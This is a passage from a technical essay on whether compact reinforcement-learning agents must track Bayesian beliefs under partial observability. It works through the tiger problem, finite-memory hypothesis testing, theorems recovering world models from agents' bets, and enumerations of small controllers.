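In a wider range of environments, an agent has to act well under several different dynamics. If it isn't told which environment it is in, it has to act without knowing which dynamics apply. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, call this problem an epistemic POMDP. Each episode starts with a randomly chosen environment, and the hidden state consists of that environment and the state within it. The problem is therefore partially observable even if the agent sees the full state within the environment. In one of their examples, an agent looks at a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess. The picture determines the label, so an agent that knew the correct labelling would need no memory, but one that has learned from a limited set of pictures should remember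 which labels it has already tried.

In a variant of the tiger problem, the noises in a run are accurate either 85% or 65% of the time, with equal probability. The agent isn't told which, and the run ends when it opens a door. The surplus of noises from one side no longer determines the belief. After three noises from the left and none from the right, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.95. After six from the left and three from the right, the surplus is again three but the probability is only 0.898, because so many conflicting noises make 65% accuracy more likely. With one decision left, the agent should open the right-hand door in the first case and listen in the second. The controller therefore has to keep a tally for each side instead of only the surplus.

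Task breadth leaves the dynamics alone and varies the goal, which the agent usually knows. Its effect is to make more features of the belief relevant to action, as the extra ticket prices did in the previous section. But new tasks have this effect only if they depend on new features. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, work out a case in which the effect soon stops. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which moves an object to an uncertain point in the plane, and pays the squared distance from that point to a goal g = (g₁, g₂). The expected cost of the first action minus that of the second is

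κ − 2(g₁d₁ + g₂d₂).

Here κ is the difference between the two actions in expected squared distance from the origin, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences in the average landing point. All three depend on the history. For a single goal, the agent needs only the value of the whole expression, which is one number. For goals along a line it needs two numbers, and for goals spread over the plane it needs three. Further goals of this kind add nothing, however complicated the hidden state may be. (The proof that three numbers are necessary covers only summaries that combine with the goal in a weighted sum like this one.)

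### How breadth affects the history table

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) contains a simple model of the usual argument from diversity. An environment has N instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Training has a total budget of optimisation, P. It can spend f(x) of this on finding a program that does an amount x of optimisation for itself whenever it runs, and it spreads the rest over the N instances. The optimisation that benefits each instance is then

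(P − f(x)) / N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks while x keeps its full value in every instance, so training should favour programs that work out what to do as they run. This toy model is about programs that search for good actions rather than hold beliefs, but similar reasoning suggests that a history table must grow in proportion to the number of environments it covers.

An agent that cannot tell two hidden environments apart has to take the same action in both, so it cannot apply a completely distinct policy to each. A ten-step policy table with two possible observations at each step has 1,023 entries, however many environments it covers.

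More entries matter as the range of environments widens. Suppose each environment produces its own fixed sequence of observations whatever the agent does. With one environment, the agent uses only ten of the 1,023 entries, and a designer could leave out the rest. With eight environments whose sequences differ within the first three observations, it uses 63. With 512 environments, one for every possible sequence of nine observations, it can use all 1,023, and further environments add none.

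A wider range of environments also makes the table's entries less redundant, so the table is harder to compress, up to the limit set by its full size. If the tiger's noises are accurate only 50% of the time, they carry no information and every entry is "listen", so one line of code can replace the table. If the agent might instead be in an environment with 85% accuracy, some entries have to differ.

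The table does grow in proportion to the number of environments if each one has a visible label. An agent that learns at the start that it is in environment 7 can follow a policy made for environment 7, and a table for 1,000 labels needs 1,000 blocks of 1,023 entries. A known goal has the same effect, so adding tasks usually multiplies the table too. But a label also removes the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in, so the extra entries give the agent no reason to hold beliefs about that.

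New environments can also bring new observations. With four possible observations instead of two, a ten-step table has 349,525 entries. But a single environment with four observations would need a table just as large, because the growth comes from the larger set of observations.

### How breadth affects the filter

A belief filter for hidden environments needs a description of the whole set of environments and a probability for each one. The earlier upper bound still applies if M is replaced with the large POMDP that combines all the environments. This POMDP's description may be short or long, depending on whether the environments follow a rule.

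Suppose the tiger's noises could have any accuracy from 51% to 99%, in steps of one percentage point, all equally probable. A loop that generates these 49 environments might take 40 characters, or 280 bits, which brings the total for the model and solver to about 2,600 bits. Changing the step from 1 to 0.001 percentage points gives 48,001 environments and adds four characters, or 28 bits.

If the environments share only their numbers of states, actions and observations, each needs its own 18 numbers, which take 144 bits, so 1,000 environments take 144,000 bits. For runs of twenty steps, the program is shorter than the table only up to about 11,500 environments. Each additional step roughly doubles that limit.

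The general program has its greatest advantage when the agent receives a full description of its environment at the start. The program then stores no model, because it can read the 18 numbers as input. Even if each number could take only eight values, there would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ possible problems, too many to have a separate controller for each. The same program of roughly 2,150 bits would solve all of them.

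The following table gives approximate lengths for 1,000 environments and runs of twenty steps.

| What the agent knows about the environment | History table | Model and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but a short rule generates the set | 1.66 million bits | 2,600 bits |
| Nothing, and the members are arbitrary | 1.66 million bits | 146,000 bits |
| An arbitrary label for each member | 1.66 billion bits | 146,000 bits |
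| A full description | 1.66 billion bits | 2,150 bits |

These are the lengths of two particular designs, and shorter programs may exist. In the second row, when the agent averages over arbitrary environments, their peculiarities may partly cancel out. In the first row, the two tallies contain everything the agent needs to know about the noises, whatever the accuracies, so a program that combines the tallies with a simple stopping rule could be much shorter than the solver.

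### Legg's bound

Even if a family of environments is easy to describe in words, predicting them can require a long program. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves this for programs that predict binary sequences. A predictor reads the bits so far and guesses the next one, and it learns a sequence if its guesses are all correct from some point on. If a predictor always gives an answer and learns every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity n or less, its own complexity must be at least n, up to a constant.

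The proof builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits, so every guess is wrong. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a few lines that reverse its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Since the predictor fails on the sequence, the sequence must have a complexity above n, and therefore the predictor's complexity can't be much below n.

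Legg also shows that a predictor of n + O(log n) bits is enough. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that number of them have produced enough bits, then follows one whose output matches the observations.

When n is 1,000, the phrase "all sequences of complexity up to 1,000" is very short, but the predictor needs about 1,000 bits because no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop producing output. A short rule for a set of environments therefore keeps the filter short only if a program can use the rule to calculate the filter's probabilities. The bound holds even with unlimited time and data, and it applies to predictors of every design, so favouring those that compute beliefs does not avoid it.

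The bound applies to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A simple predictor can still learn many sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a short program that looks for repetition can learn any sequence that repeats a fixed block, even a random block of a million bits. A program that predicts a whole family of sequences can therefore be much shorter than a description of one member. *Risks from Learned Optimization* makes a similar point with a maze. The list of turns through one long maze may take more bits than a general program for solving mazes, so selection for short programs could produce the general solver even if training included only that maze.

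The saving is smaller if we also count the bits needed to correct mistakes. Suppose a random block of 1,000 bits repeats forever. A predictor that stores the block needs about 1,000 bits and is never wrong. One that learns the block might need only a few hundred bits, but it gets about half its guesses wrong the first time through, and correcting them takes about 1,000 bits. Under the two-part code, learning the block therefore has no advantage over storing it.

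### Bets that force an agent to remember

The calculations so far compare program lengths. Other researchers study what any agent must know or remember if it performs well on enough tasks, regardless of the length of its program. Wentworth's richness condition required the exactly optimal action to differ somewhere, whereas Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, obtains similar results for agents that make some mistakes.

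The tasks are bets on future observations. A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of possible results. After some history, the agent bets either that the result will fall in this set or that it won't. It then carries out the actions and wins if its bet was right. In the tiger problem, one test is to listen once more and see whether the noise comes from the left. If the belief in "left" is 0.85, the probability of this is

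0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745.

Let m be the distance of the test's probability from ½, here 0.245. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent chooses the worse bet with probability w, it loses 2mw compared with the optimum. Dividing by the best achievable value, ½ + m, gives its regret as a fraction of that value:

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

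In this example, an agent that makes the wrong bet 10% of the time has a regret of 6.6%. The same formula also shows that low regret limits how often an agent can be wrong on bets that are not close to even. If an agent's average regret is 1% and 80% of its bets have a margin of at least 0.245, it can choose wrongly on at most 1.9% of those bets.

Nayebi uses this to limit aliasing, which means giving two histories the same memory state. Consider the noises left-left-right and left-right-right. Both end with a noise from the right, but the beliefs in "left" are 0.85 and 0.15. The probability that the next noise comes from the left is 0.745 after the first history and 0.255 after the second. An agent with the same memory state after both has to bet in the same way, so whatever it does, its chances of being wrong in the two cases average ½. Its average regret on this pair is at least

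½ × 4 × 0.245 / (1 + 2 × 0.245) ≈ 33%.

If aliased pairs with a margin this large make up 10% of the evaluation, the total regret is at least 3.3%, so an agent with lower regret cannot be merging that many such pairs. The theorem holds for agents that randomise and depends only on average performance, but the evaluation must include bets that separate the histories. As Nayebi says, no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states if its goals never require it to.

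The same idea applies to hidden environments. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but the environments that produced them call for opposite confident bets. An agent with low enough regret must then remember something that distinguishes the two histories. It doesn't need to remember this difference if the right bets are all the same.

### Even odds and many thresholds

Even-odds bets show which outcome is more probable, but not always by how much. Nayebi demonstrates this with an environment of four states. The agent starts in one of two states that look the same, and the probability r that it starts in the first is more than ½. Every action in the first state leads to a state that shows 0 forever, and every action in the second leads to a state that shows 1 forever.

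The future is either all zeros or all ones, so the probability of winning any bet is 0, 1 − r, r or 1. The agent should bet on a set of results whenever the set includes the all-zero sequence. This rule is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.99, so we can't tell which of these probabilities is correct from perfect performance on every even-odds bet.

This limitation depends on the environment. In the tiger problem, every noise is partly random, so an agent can bet on events with many different probabilities. Some sets of fifteen-noise sequences have a total probability of about 0.55 if the tiger is on the left and less than 0.001 if it is on the right. Such a set has a probability of about 0.47 when the belief in "left" is 0.85, and 0.53 when it is 0.97. The right bet is different for each belief, and an agent that merges the two beliefs has a regret of about 6% on this test.

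To recover the probability itself in every environment, Nayebi replaces the even-odds bet with a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning. The agent chooses between the same test and each of K lotteries with evenly spaced chances. With ten lotteries, the chances are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the test has a probability of 0.745, an optimal agent prefers it to the first seven lotteries and prefers the last three lotteries to it. From these choices, an observer estimates the probability as 7/10.

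If the agent's average regret over these choices is δ, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

2δ + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is therefore at most 0.05. With 1% regret, the limit rises to 0.15, and using 100 lotteries instead of ten lowers it only to 0.14. Adding lotteries soon stops helping unless the agent is very nearly optimal.

The list of probabilities for all tests is the agent's predictive state. In a finite POMDP, the belief determines this list, but different beliefs can give the same list if two hidden states never lead to different observations. An agent that does well on many lotteries must carry enough information to approximate the tested part of the list, which it can do by keeping a complete log. Nayebi also proves that an observer can sometimes recover the rule by which these probabilities change, if the rule is linear and a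 finite set of tests is enough to express it. But the observer calculates the rule from the agent's bets, so the agent need not use it to update its memory.

### Models recovered from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves an earlier theorem for worlds in which nothing is hidden. It shows how to recover a world's transition probabilities from an agent that pursues many long goals in it. To find the probability *p* that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, an observer gives the agent the goal of returning to *s* and taking action *a* there *n* times. The agent's first move commits it either to "at most *r* of these attempts will lead to *s′*" or to "more than *r* will". As *r* rises, a competent agent switches from the second alternative to the first near the typical number of successes, which is about *pn*, so dividing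 the switching point by *n* gives an estimate of *p*.

Let n now be the maximum number of successive sub-goals in the goals the agent can handle. Let δ be its largest shortfall in success probability, as a fraction of the best possible. The error in p is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, 101 sub-goals and perfect performance, the error bound is about 0.065. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound rises to 0.092. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the bound useless. The average error still fell roughly as 1/√n because the agents performed well on average.

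The result does not extend to agents whose goals all concern the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. They also state that their main theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. As they note, the theorem covers only fully observed worlds. These have no hidden state, so the observer recovers a fixed description of the dynamics rather than a belief about a hidden state.

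*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and agents that cannot see the state. The shortfall must be below ½, because an agent that chooses between the two alternatives by tossing a coin always achieves at least half the best success probability. The proof for hidden states uses goals about the true states, such as how often action a leads from s to s′, even though the agent may never find out whether it has reached them.

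After its first choice, the agent can move at random. There is no time limit, so it will eventually take action a in state s as many times as necessary, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The agent has to know whether more than r successes are likely, but it never has to know which state it is in. The theorem therefore holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. An agent can satisfy it by knowing the dynamics and making one good choice at the start, without tracking any belief.

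Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer to observations instead of true states. An agent can then be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities in a world where everything looks the same. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false, since moving at random would no longer be optimal. Nayebi's theorem is more relevant to whether agents need beliefs, because the right bets there depend on what the agent has observed.

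*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) varies the environment rather than the task. It shows that an observer can recover an approximate causal model from an agent that does well under a large set of changes to the variables in its environment. As long as the agent's regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. However, the observer needs the agent's policy for each change, so the agent has to know which change has occurred. The theorem also excludes cases in which the agent's action affects the outcome by changing the environment, so it doesn't apply to most POMDPs.

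Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs more knowledge to handle new environments than to handle new goals. Suppose a state consists of two variables that change together. Knowing the probabilities of the next state is enough to plan for any goal. But those probabilities generally don't show which variable influences the other, and an agent needs to know this to predict what happens when someone interferes with one of them.

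### Adding a preference for small agents

None of these theorems assumes that the agent is small or simple. An agent that uses a giant table of histories and goals, or one that keeps a complete log, can satisfy all of them. A wider range of environments and tasks requires the agent to keep certain distinctions, while a limit on size discourages it from keeping others.

Nayebi works out what follows when an agent must have minimal memory as well as low regret. Each history has a list of the right bets on every test in the evaluation, with a blank wherever the probability is too close to ½. A memory is minimal if it never separates two histories with the same list. Nayebi also assumes that whenever two lists differ, the two histories call for opposite confident bets on some test in the evaluation. Under these conditions, minimal memory states correspond one to one with the lists as regret goes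 to zero, so any two agents that meet the conditions have the same memory states, apart from their labels.

Such an agent remembers a list of confident bets, which may be much coarser than the belief. In the four-state environment, the list at the start is the same for r = 0.7 and r = 0.9 if only margins of at least 0.1 count as confident. The result also concerns only which histories share a memory state, not how the agent moves from one memory state to the next.

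A preference for short programs helps rule out tables, especially when there are many possible tasks. In the tiger problem, an agent could bet on 256 different events over the next three noises, and about 4.3 billion over the next five. A table with a bet for each event after every sequence of up to nine noises would need about 262,000 entries for three noises and 4.4 trillion for five. A filter that tracks the belief and adds up the probabilities of the sequences in an event needs almost the same code for both. The log-keeping recorder also needs almost the same code for both, so short length alone still doesn't select the filter.

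### Where breadth helps and where it hurts

A wider range of tasks helps the argument most when the tasks pose many different questions about the same hidden state. In the original tiger problem, only an observer's decoder converts the controller's surplus of noises into a probability. An agent that has to choose between a bet on the tiger's position and a lottery of any given probability must make this conversion itself, or do something equivalent, such as converting the lottery's probability into a surplus. The extra tasks make the observer's decoder part of the agent's program, which gives the fifth premise much more content than the five-state controller could.

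Hidden variation also strengthens the first premise, since an agent may need memory even where it sees the whole state. But if memory is limited, hidden variation can weaken the case for a literal filter. With 48,001 possible accuracies and two doors, a general filter has to store 96,001 probabilities. The two tallies contain the same information as those probabilities, because they determine how probable the noises were under each accuracy. The wider range of environments has removed the original shortcut, but an agent can still use the tallies as another, so the fourth premise is still in doubt.

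A wide range of environments can even favour a policy that relies less on a model. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map or look through the windows of the enclosures. Reading the map works perfectly in the zoos where the robot trained, while looking through the windows succeeds 95% of the time in every zoo. If the robot would misread more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is better. The robot then has to remember which windows it has tried, but it doesn't have to work out from the map where the otters probably are.

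## Small controllers that do well without tracking beliefs

The five-state tiger controller is shorter than a belief filter, but it still steps through the same beliefs a filter would compute. A more serious objection to the fourth premise is that when memory is very limited, the best controller may not be a coarse copy of the filter.

### Two hypotheses and a few memory states

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, studied an agent that receives an endless stream of independent observations and must say which of two hypotheses is true. The agent has m memory states and moves between them by a fixed rule, which may involve chance. Its error is the long-run probability that its current answer is wrong. The tiger problem fits this setup if the tiger stays behind one door forever and the agent must say where it is after each noise. A Bayesian agent with unlimited memory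 approaches certainty, so its error is zero.

The result depends on the likelihood ratio of an observation, which is its probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Let γ be the largest possible ratio divided by the smallest. For the tiger's noises these are 17/3 and 3/17, so γ is about 32. If the hypotheses start out equally probable, the lowest error that a machine with m states can approach is

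1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2)).

A rounded posterior falls well short of the limit, though it is an obvious candidate for the best machine. It works as a capped counter, in which each state stands for how many more noises have come from one side than the other. The counter moves up or down by one after each noise, but stays where it is if that would take it past the end of its range.

| Memory states | Error of the capped counter | Lowest error that any machine can approach |
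|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 0.097% |

Hellman and Cover's machine is also a counter, with one change. When it is in an end state and a noise comes from the other side, it steps back only with a small probability δ. As *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) explains, the machine then spends more of its time in the end states, where it is least likely to be wrong. With five states and a δ of 1%, the error is 0.12%. A smaller δ brings the error closer to 0.097%, but no positive δ achieves it. In general, no best machine exists, because machines can get as close to the limit as one likes without reaching it.

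The argument in Cover and Hellman (1970), *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, also shows where the limit comes from. A state's odds are the number of times likelier the machine is to be in it when the tiger is on the left than when it is on the right. If the states are ranked by these odds, then in the long run the machine crosses a line between two neighbours upwards as often as downwards. From any given state, an upward move is at most 17/3 times as likely with the tiger on the left as with it on the right, and a downward move is at least 3/17 times as likely. The odds of neighbouring states therefore differ by a factor of at most (17/3)², which is γ. With m states, there are m − 1 such steps between the lowest odds and the highest.

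An observer can still decode a probability from each state. In the five-state machine, the tiger is on the left 50% of the time that the machine is in the middle state, 97% of the time in the next state up, and 99.9% in the top one. But these probabilities don't change by Bayes' rule, which would turn 0.5 into 0.85 after one noise, so the machine fails sense 3 of computing beliefs. The capped counter fails it too, since its states have the same odds, but the five-state machine departs much further from Bayesian updating because its random exits make it ignore 99 out of 100 pieces of contrary evidence.

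The machine ignores even more information when there are more than two possible observations. According to *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026), it changes state only after the observation that most favours one hypothesis or the one that most favours the other. It stays in the same state after any other observation, however informative a Bayesian would find it.

In the tiger problem, however, the random exits save less than one bit of memory, because a capped counter with 2(m − 1) states has exactly the error that the formula gives as the limit for m states. They save more in lopsided problems. Suppose a coin either is fair or lands heads 99.99% of the time. A machine with two states, "fair" and "biased", can move to "biased" with a probability of 1% after each head and return to "fair" after any tail. Its error is about 1%. A machine without randomness could instead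 count heads in a row and answer "biased" after six, but it would need seven states to do about as well.

*On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that this advantage has no upper limit. For any number of states, there is a problem on which every deterministic machine of that size does hardly better than guessing, while a two-state randomized machine is almost always right. But *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) shows that for any single problem, a fixed number of extra bits, whatever the size of the memory, is enough for deterministic machines to do as well as randomized ones.

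These results also depend on what counts as memory. The memory count leaves out the source of randomness. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz point out in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* that a machine could extract random bits from its observations, but would then have to store them. They also mention Cover's result that four memory states are enough to bring the error down to zero if the rule can change with time. The four states don't include the memory the agent would need to keep track of time.

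### When old evidence stops mattering

Hellman and Cover's world never changes. If the tiger can move, old noises become less relevant, and an agent may lose nothing by forgetting them. Monte and Said (2010), in *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, study an agent that repeatedly guesses which of two states the world is in. Each signal is correct with probability q, and the world switches states with probability α between signals. They prove that if

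α ≥ q(1 − q),

an agent with two memory states that always follows the latest signal earns as much in the long run as an unlimited Bayesian.

For noises with 85% accuracy, the threshold is 12.75%. Suppose the tiger changes doors 20% of the time. Even after a long run of noises from the left, the belief in "left" cannot rise above 0.77, because the tiger may just have moved. A contrary noise lowers a belief of 0.85 to exactly 0.5 and any lower belief to below 0.5, so one contrary noise always changes the Bayesian's guess. The belief still varies with older noises, but those variations never affect the action, and the two-state agent doesn't record them.

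Monte and Said also show that for an agent with two memory states, the best symmetric rule in a changing world needs no randomness, however rarely the world changes. This doesn't hold for larger memories. If the tiger moves once in 10,000 noises on average, a five-state capped counter is wrong about 1.9% of the time. If the counter instead leaves an end state with probability 10% after a contrary noise, the error rate falls to about 0.5%.

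When the tiger moves less often than the threshold, an agent may need more than the latest noise, but only a window of recent ones. Suppose two agents start with different beliefs and hear the same noises. Each noise multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor, so the difference between their log odds stays the same. The chance α that the tiger has moved then pulls both beliefs towards 0.5, which shrinks the difference to at most 1 − 2α of its former size. If α is 10%, twenty noises reduce it to about 1% or less. An agent that remembers only the last twenty noises can therefore work out nearly the correct belief by assuming a belief of 0.5 before them.

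When observations are informative, a short window can be enough even in a world that never changes. If the tiger stays where it is, the majority of the last nine noises is wrong only 0.56% of the time. But a window uses memory inefficiently. Storing nine noises takes 512 states, while Hellman and Cover's machine is equally accurate with four. Berg and colleagues compare three deterministic designs with S memory states. The error falls only as a power of S if the machine stores the first few observations, exponentially in √S if it counts them, and exponentially in S if it waits for a long run of identical observations.

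The third design discards a lot of evidence, because a single contrary observation erases the run so far. Berg and colleagues show that it still performs almost as well as the best deterministic machine when one hypothesis makes an observation almost certain, as with the heavily biased coin. It does worse when the hypotheses mirror each other, as in the tiger problem. With five states, it would decide in that problem after two noises in a row from the same side and be wrong 4.8% of the time.

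Cohen and Parmentier (2022), in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*, tested memoryless policies, which use only the latest observation, on a large public library of POMDPs. For 60% of the problems, the best such policy came within 20% of the optimum, which surprised them. But memoryless policies can also be arbitrarily bad. In the original tiger problem, an agent that remembers only the latest noise can do no better than listen forever. Cohen and Parmentier's own method keeps an exact belief about the present and uses memoryless policies only to estimate how well the agent will do later. It was competitive with leading algorithms, so a crude plan for the future can work well alongside an exact belief.

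### Every program with up to five states

The examples so far show that good controllers needn't resemble a filter, but not how common such controllers are. Ma and Hermundstad (2024), in *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, answered this for one task by listing every small program. In the task, an animal repeatedly chooses between two ports. One gives a reward 40% of the time and the other 10%, and at each step there is a 5% chance that these probabilities swap. Each memory state of a program specifies which port to choose, the next state after a reward and the next state after no reward.

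A program's five states can be labelled and connected in 312.5 million ways. Ma and Hermundstad removed duplicates and programs that get stuck or run in fixed cycles, which left 268,536 programs with up to five states. Their standard for a good program was "win-stay, lose-go", a two-state program that repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure. 4,230 programs met this standard.

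They called a program structurally Bayesian if they could build it by rounding a belief. To build one, they divided the range of beliefs into equal intervals, one per memory state, and assigned each interval the port more likely to be good. They then updated the belief by Bayes' rule and moved to the nearest or second-nearest interval. Only 58 of the good programs fit this description.

| Maximum number of states | Programs | Good programs | Structurally Bayesian among the good |
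|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 129 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5,108 | 108 | 26 |
| 5 | 268,536 | 4,230 | 58 |

Some of the others do things that no belief tracker would do here. One has a loop in which it switches ports after a failure and also after a reward, although a reward always makes the current port more likely to be the good one. But when Ma and Hermundstad compared the choice sequences of 4,492 programs, including some weaker ones, they found that about a third behaved much like the Bayesian programs despite being wired differently. Only 12.5% were both clearly non-Bayesian in behaviour and easy to tell apart from the rest.

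Choosing at random earns 0.25 rewards per step, and a Bayesian with unlimited memory earns 0.316. The best five-state program earns 0.304, which is 96% of the Bayesian's rate, but its gain over chance is only 82% of the Bayesian's. Win-stay, lose-go earns 0.278, and its gain over chance is 42% of the Bayesian's.

The threshold for a good program is therefore low, and the figure of 58 out of 4,230 describes typical good programs rather than the best. A direct calculation shows that one of the best programs tracks a rounded belief. It has two states for the first port and three for the second. After a reward it moves to the most confident state for its current port, and after a failure it moves one step towards the other port. It earns about 0.3045 per step, matching the best rate in the enumeration. If the five states stand for equally spaced beliefs, with the middle one at 0.5, applying Bayes'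 rule and rounding to the nearest state produces exactly these moves.

In this task, at least one five-state program that is the best, or extremely close to it, is Bayesian in structure, as are all the good programs with two or three states. Non-Bayesian programs outnumber Bayesian ones at five states because there are many more ways to build them. So a selection process that stops at the first program to beat win-stay, lose-go will probably find a non-Bayesian one, while a process that continues until it finds the highest reward may well end up with a rounded belief.

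The number of good programs also depends on the task's settings. Ma and Hermundstad chose settings that leave a wide gap between win-stay, lose-go and the Bayesian optimum. When the ports swap more often, the gap narrows and there are far fewer good programs, which is consistent with Monte and Said's theorem.

### Searching for short programs

Counting memory states is not the same as measuring description length. Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024), in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, measured length more directly. They wrote strategies in a small language with arithmetic, conditionals, lists of numbers and commands for choosing actions. A strategy consists of a starting memory, a first choice, a rule for updating the memory and a rule for acting. Longer programs have lower prior probability, and the search looks for programs with a high value of

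β × (expected reward) + log(prior probability).

The number β sets how much length a unit of reward is worth.

Correa and colleagues' first task has two slot machines, or "arms", and lasts twenty trials. Each arm's chance of paying out is fixed but unknown, and every value is equally likely. A Bayesian's evidence consists of four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm. Correa and colleagues traced a frontier of programs, those for which they found no other program that was both simpler and better.

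Win-stay, lose-shift, also called win-stay, lose-go, is at the simple end. Its program never updates its memory, since the last action and reward are available anyway. By direct calculation, it gains about half as much over chance as an agent that knew which arm was better. Partial accumulators, which are further along the frontier, tally only some outcomes. A full accumulator does much better. It adds one to an arm's tally after a win on that arm or a loss on the other, then chooses the arm with the higher tally. Most programs that did even better were minor variants of it, such as one that gives more weight to results from the arm it didn't try first.

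Like the tiger counter, the accumulator depends only on the difference between its two tallies. In this task the difference doesn't determine the correct belief, because a loss on one arm gives no information about the other. It would in a simpler world where one arm pays out with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. There, a loss on one arm favors the other arm exactly as much as a win on that other arm would. The short program therefore acts as a belief tracker for the wrong world. Decoding its memory with the true model shows that it fails sense 1, but someone free to choose the model can call it perfectly Bayesian.

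In a second task, the reward probabilities of three arms drifted over 500 trials. One program the search found keeps its choice after a win and picks at random after a loss. A longer one counts consecutive losses, leaves an arm after three, and restarts the count after any win. It resembles the five-state program for the two ports, which also resets after a reward and takes one step back after each failure. The five-state design comes from rounding a belief, but the program search found a similar one without any command for Bayes' rule.

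Correa and colleagues searched randomly, so they may have missed shorter programs. They also acknowledge that their measure penalises length but not memory or other resources used in running the program. Their frontier is still directly relevant to the fourth premise, because it shows that simple tallies and loss counters emerge when length itself is penalised.

### Demanding more accuracy or more breadth

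A defender of the premise can reply that these tasks are narrow and that small controllers fall behind on more demanding ones. Cover and Hellman's bandit problem supports part of this reply. An agent with m memory states tosses one of two coins at each step and tries to use the one that lands heads more often. It knows the two biases but not which coin has which. If the biases are 0.9 and 0.8, eight states are enough to use the better coin 99% of the time. If they are 0.5 and 0.501, no agent with 500 states can use the better coin more than about 73% of the time, and reaching 99% takes about 2,300 states.

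But 2,300 states take only about 11 bits of memory, and a program that counts to a higher limit is hardly longer. The extra memory also doesn't make the machine more Bayesian. For any fixed number of states, the machines that approach Hellman and Cover's limit nearly always ignore contrary evidence at the ends of their range. In the foraging task, more accuracy may favour rounded beliefs, but enumeration can't settle this much beyond five states, since Ma and Hermundstad describe enumeration as difficult at six states and infeasible at seven.

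A stronger reply is to test the programs on more than one version of the task. If the ports give rewards 90% and 60% of the time instead of 40% and 10%, failures become rare and informative, as rewards were in the original task. The five-state program that earned 0.3045 in the original now waits too long before switching and earns 0.796 per step, not much more than the 0.75 from choosing at random. Win-stay, lose-go earns 0.824. Averaged over both versions, the two programs earn almost exactly the same, 0.55, so the three extra states provide no advantage on average.

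A belief filter, by contrast, needs only two of its numbers changed to handle the new ports. Ma and Hermundstad suggest that strategies that look slightly wrong in one task may be best for another, or may balance out over several. Win-stay, lose-go fits this description, since it does much worse than the five-state program in one version of the task and better in the other.

Searching for good controllers by trial and error may also produce ones with more memory than they need. Lusena and colleagues ran three search methods on ten small POMDPs, and the methods were more likely to reach an optimal policy when they had more memory states than the policy needed. A controller with extra memory can keep distinctions that neither the task nor a belief requires.

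## Keeping only the information that decisions need

A belief filter can also remember more than its task requires, because it tracks every feature of the hidden state, including those that never affect the reward. Pressure towards small size should remove those features from the agent's memory, so the most compact successful agent would store less than the full belief, even in tasks too demanding for the small controllers of the previous section.

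### Summaries that predict reward and themselves

An information state, which determines the expected reward and its own next value, can leave out whatever decisions don't need. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, write these two conditions, for a summary z of the history h and every action a, as

E[r | h, a] = E[r | z, a]

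P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a)

The upper equation is reward prediction, and the lower one is self-prediction, where z′ is the summary's next value. A summary that never changes trivially satisfies self-prediction, while one that satisfies only reward prediction may be useless to the agent one step later.

The belief also predicts the next observation, which neither equation requires. Subramanian and colleagues illustrate the difference with a world whose state has two separate components, only one of which affects the reward. The other is like a television that shows random pictures. The component that affects the reward is an information state by itself, although it isn't enough to predict everything the agent will see next.

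Some information states don't look like probability distributions. In a model of machine maintenance, the agent needs only the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then. These two numbers determine the belief, but an agent can keep them without knowing how fast the machine wears out. In a linear system with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the agent needs only the mean of the belief, because the spread around it doesn't depend on what the agent observes.

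### Ten rooms with tigers

Suppose a building has k rooms, each with two doors and a tiger behind one of them. The tigers' positions are independent. Whenever the agent listens, it hears one noise from each room, and each noise comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Only the doors in room 1 bring reward.

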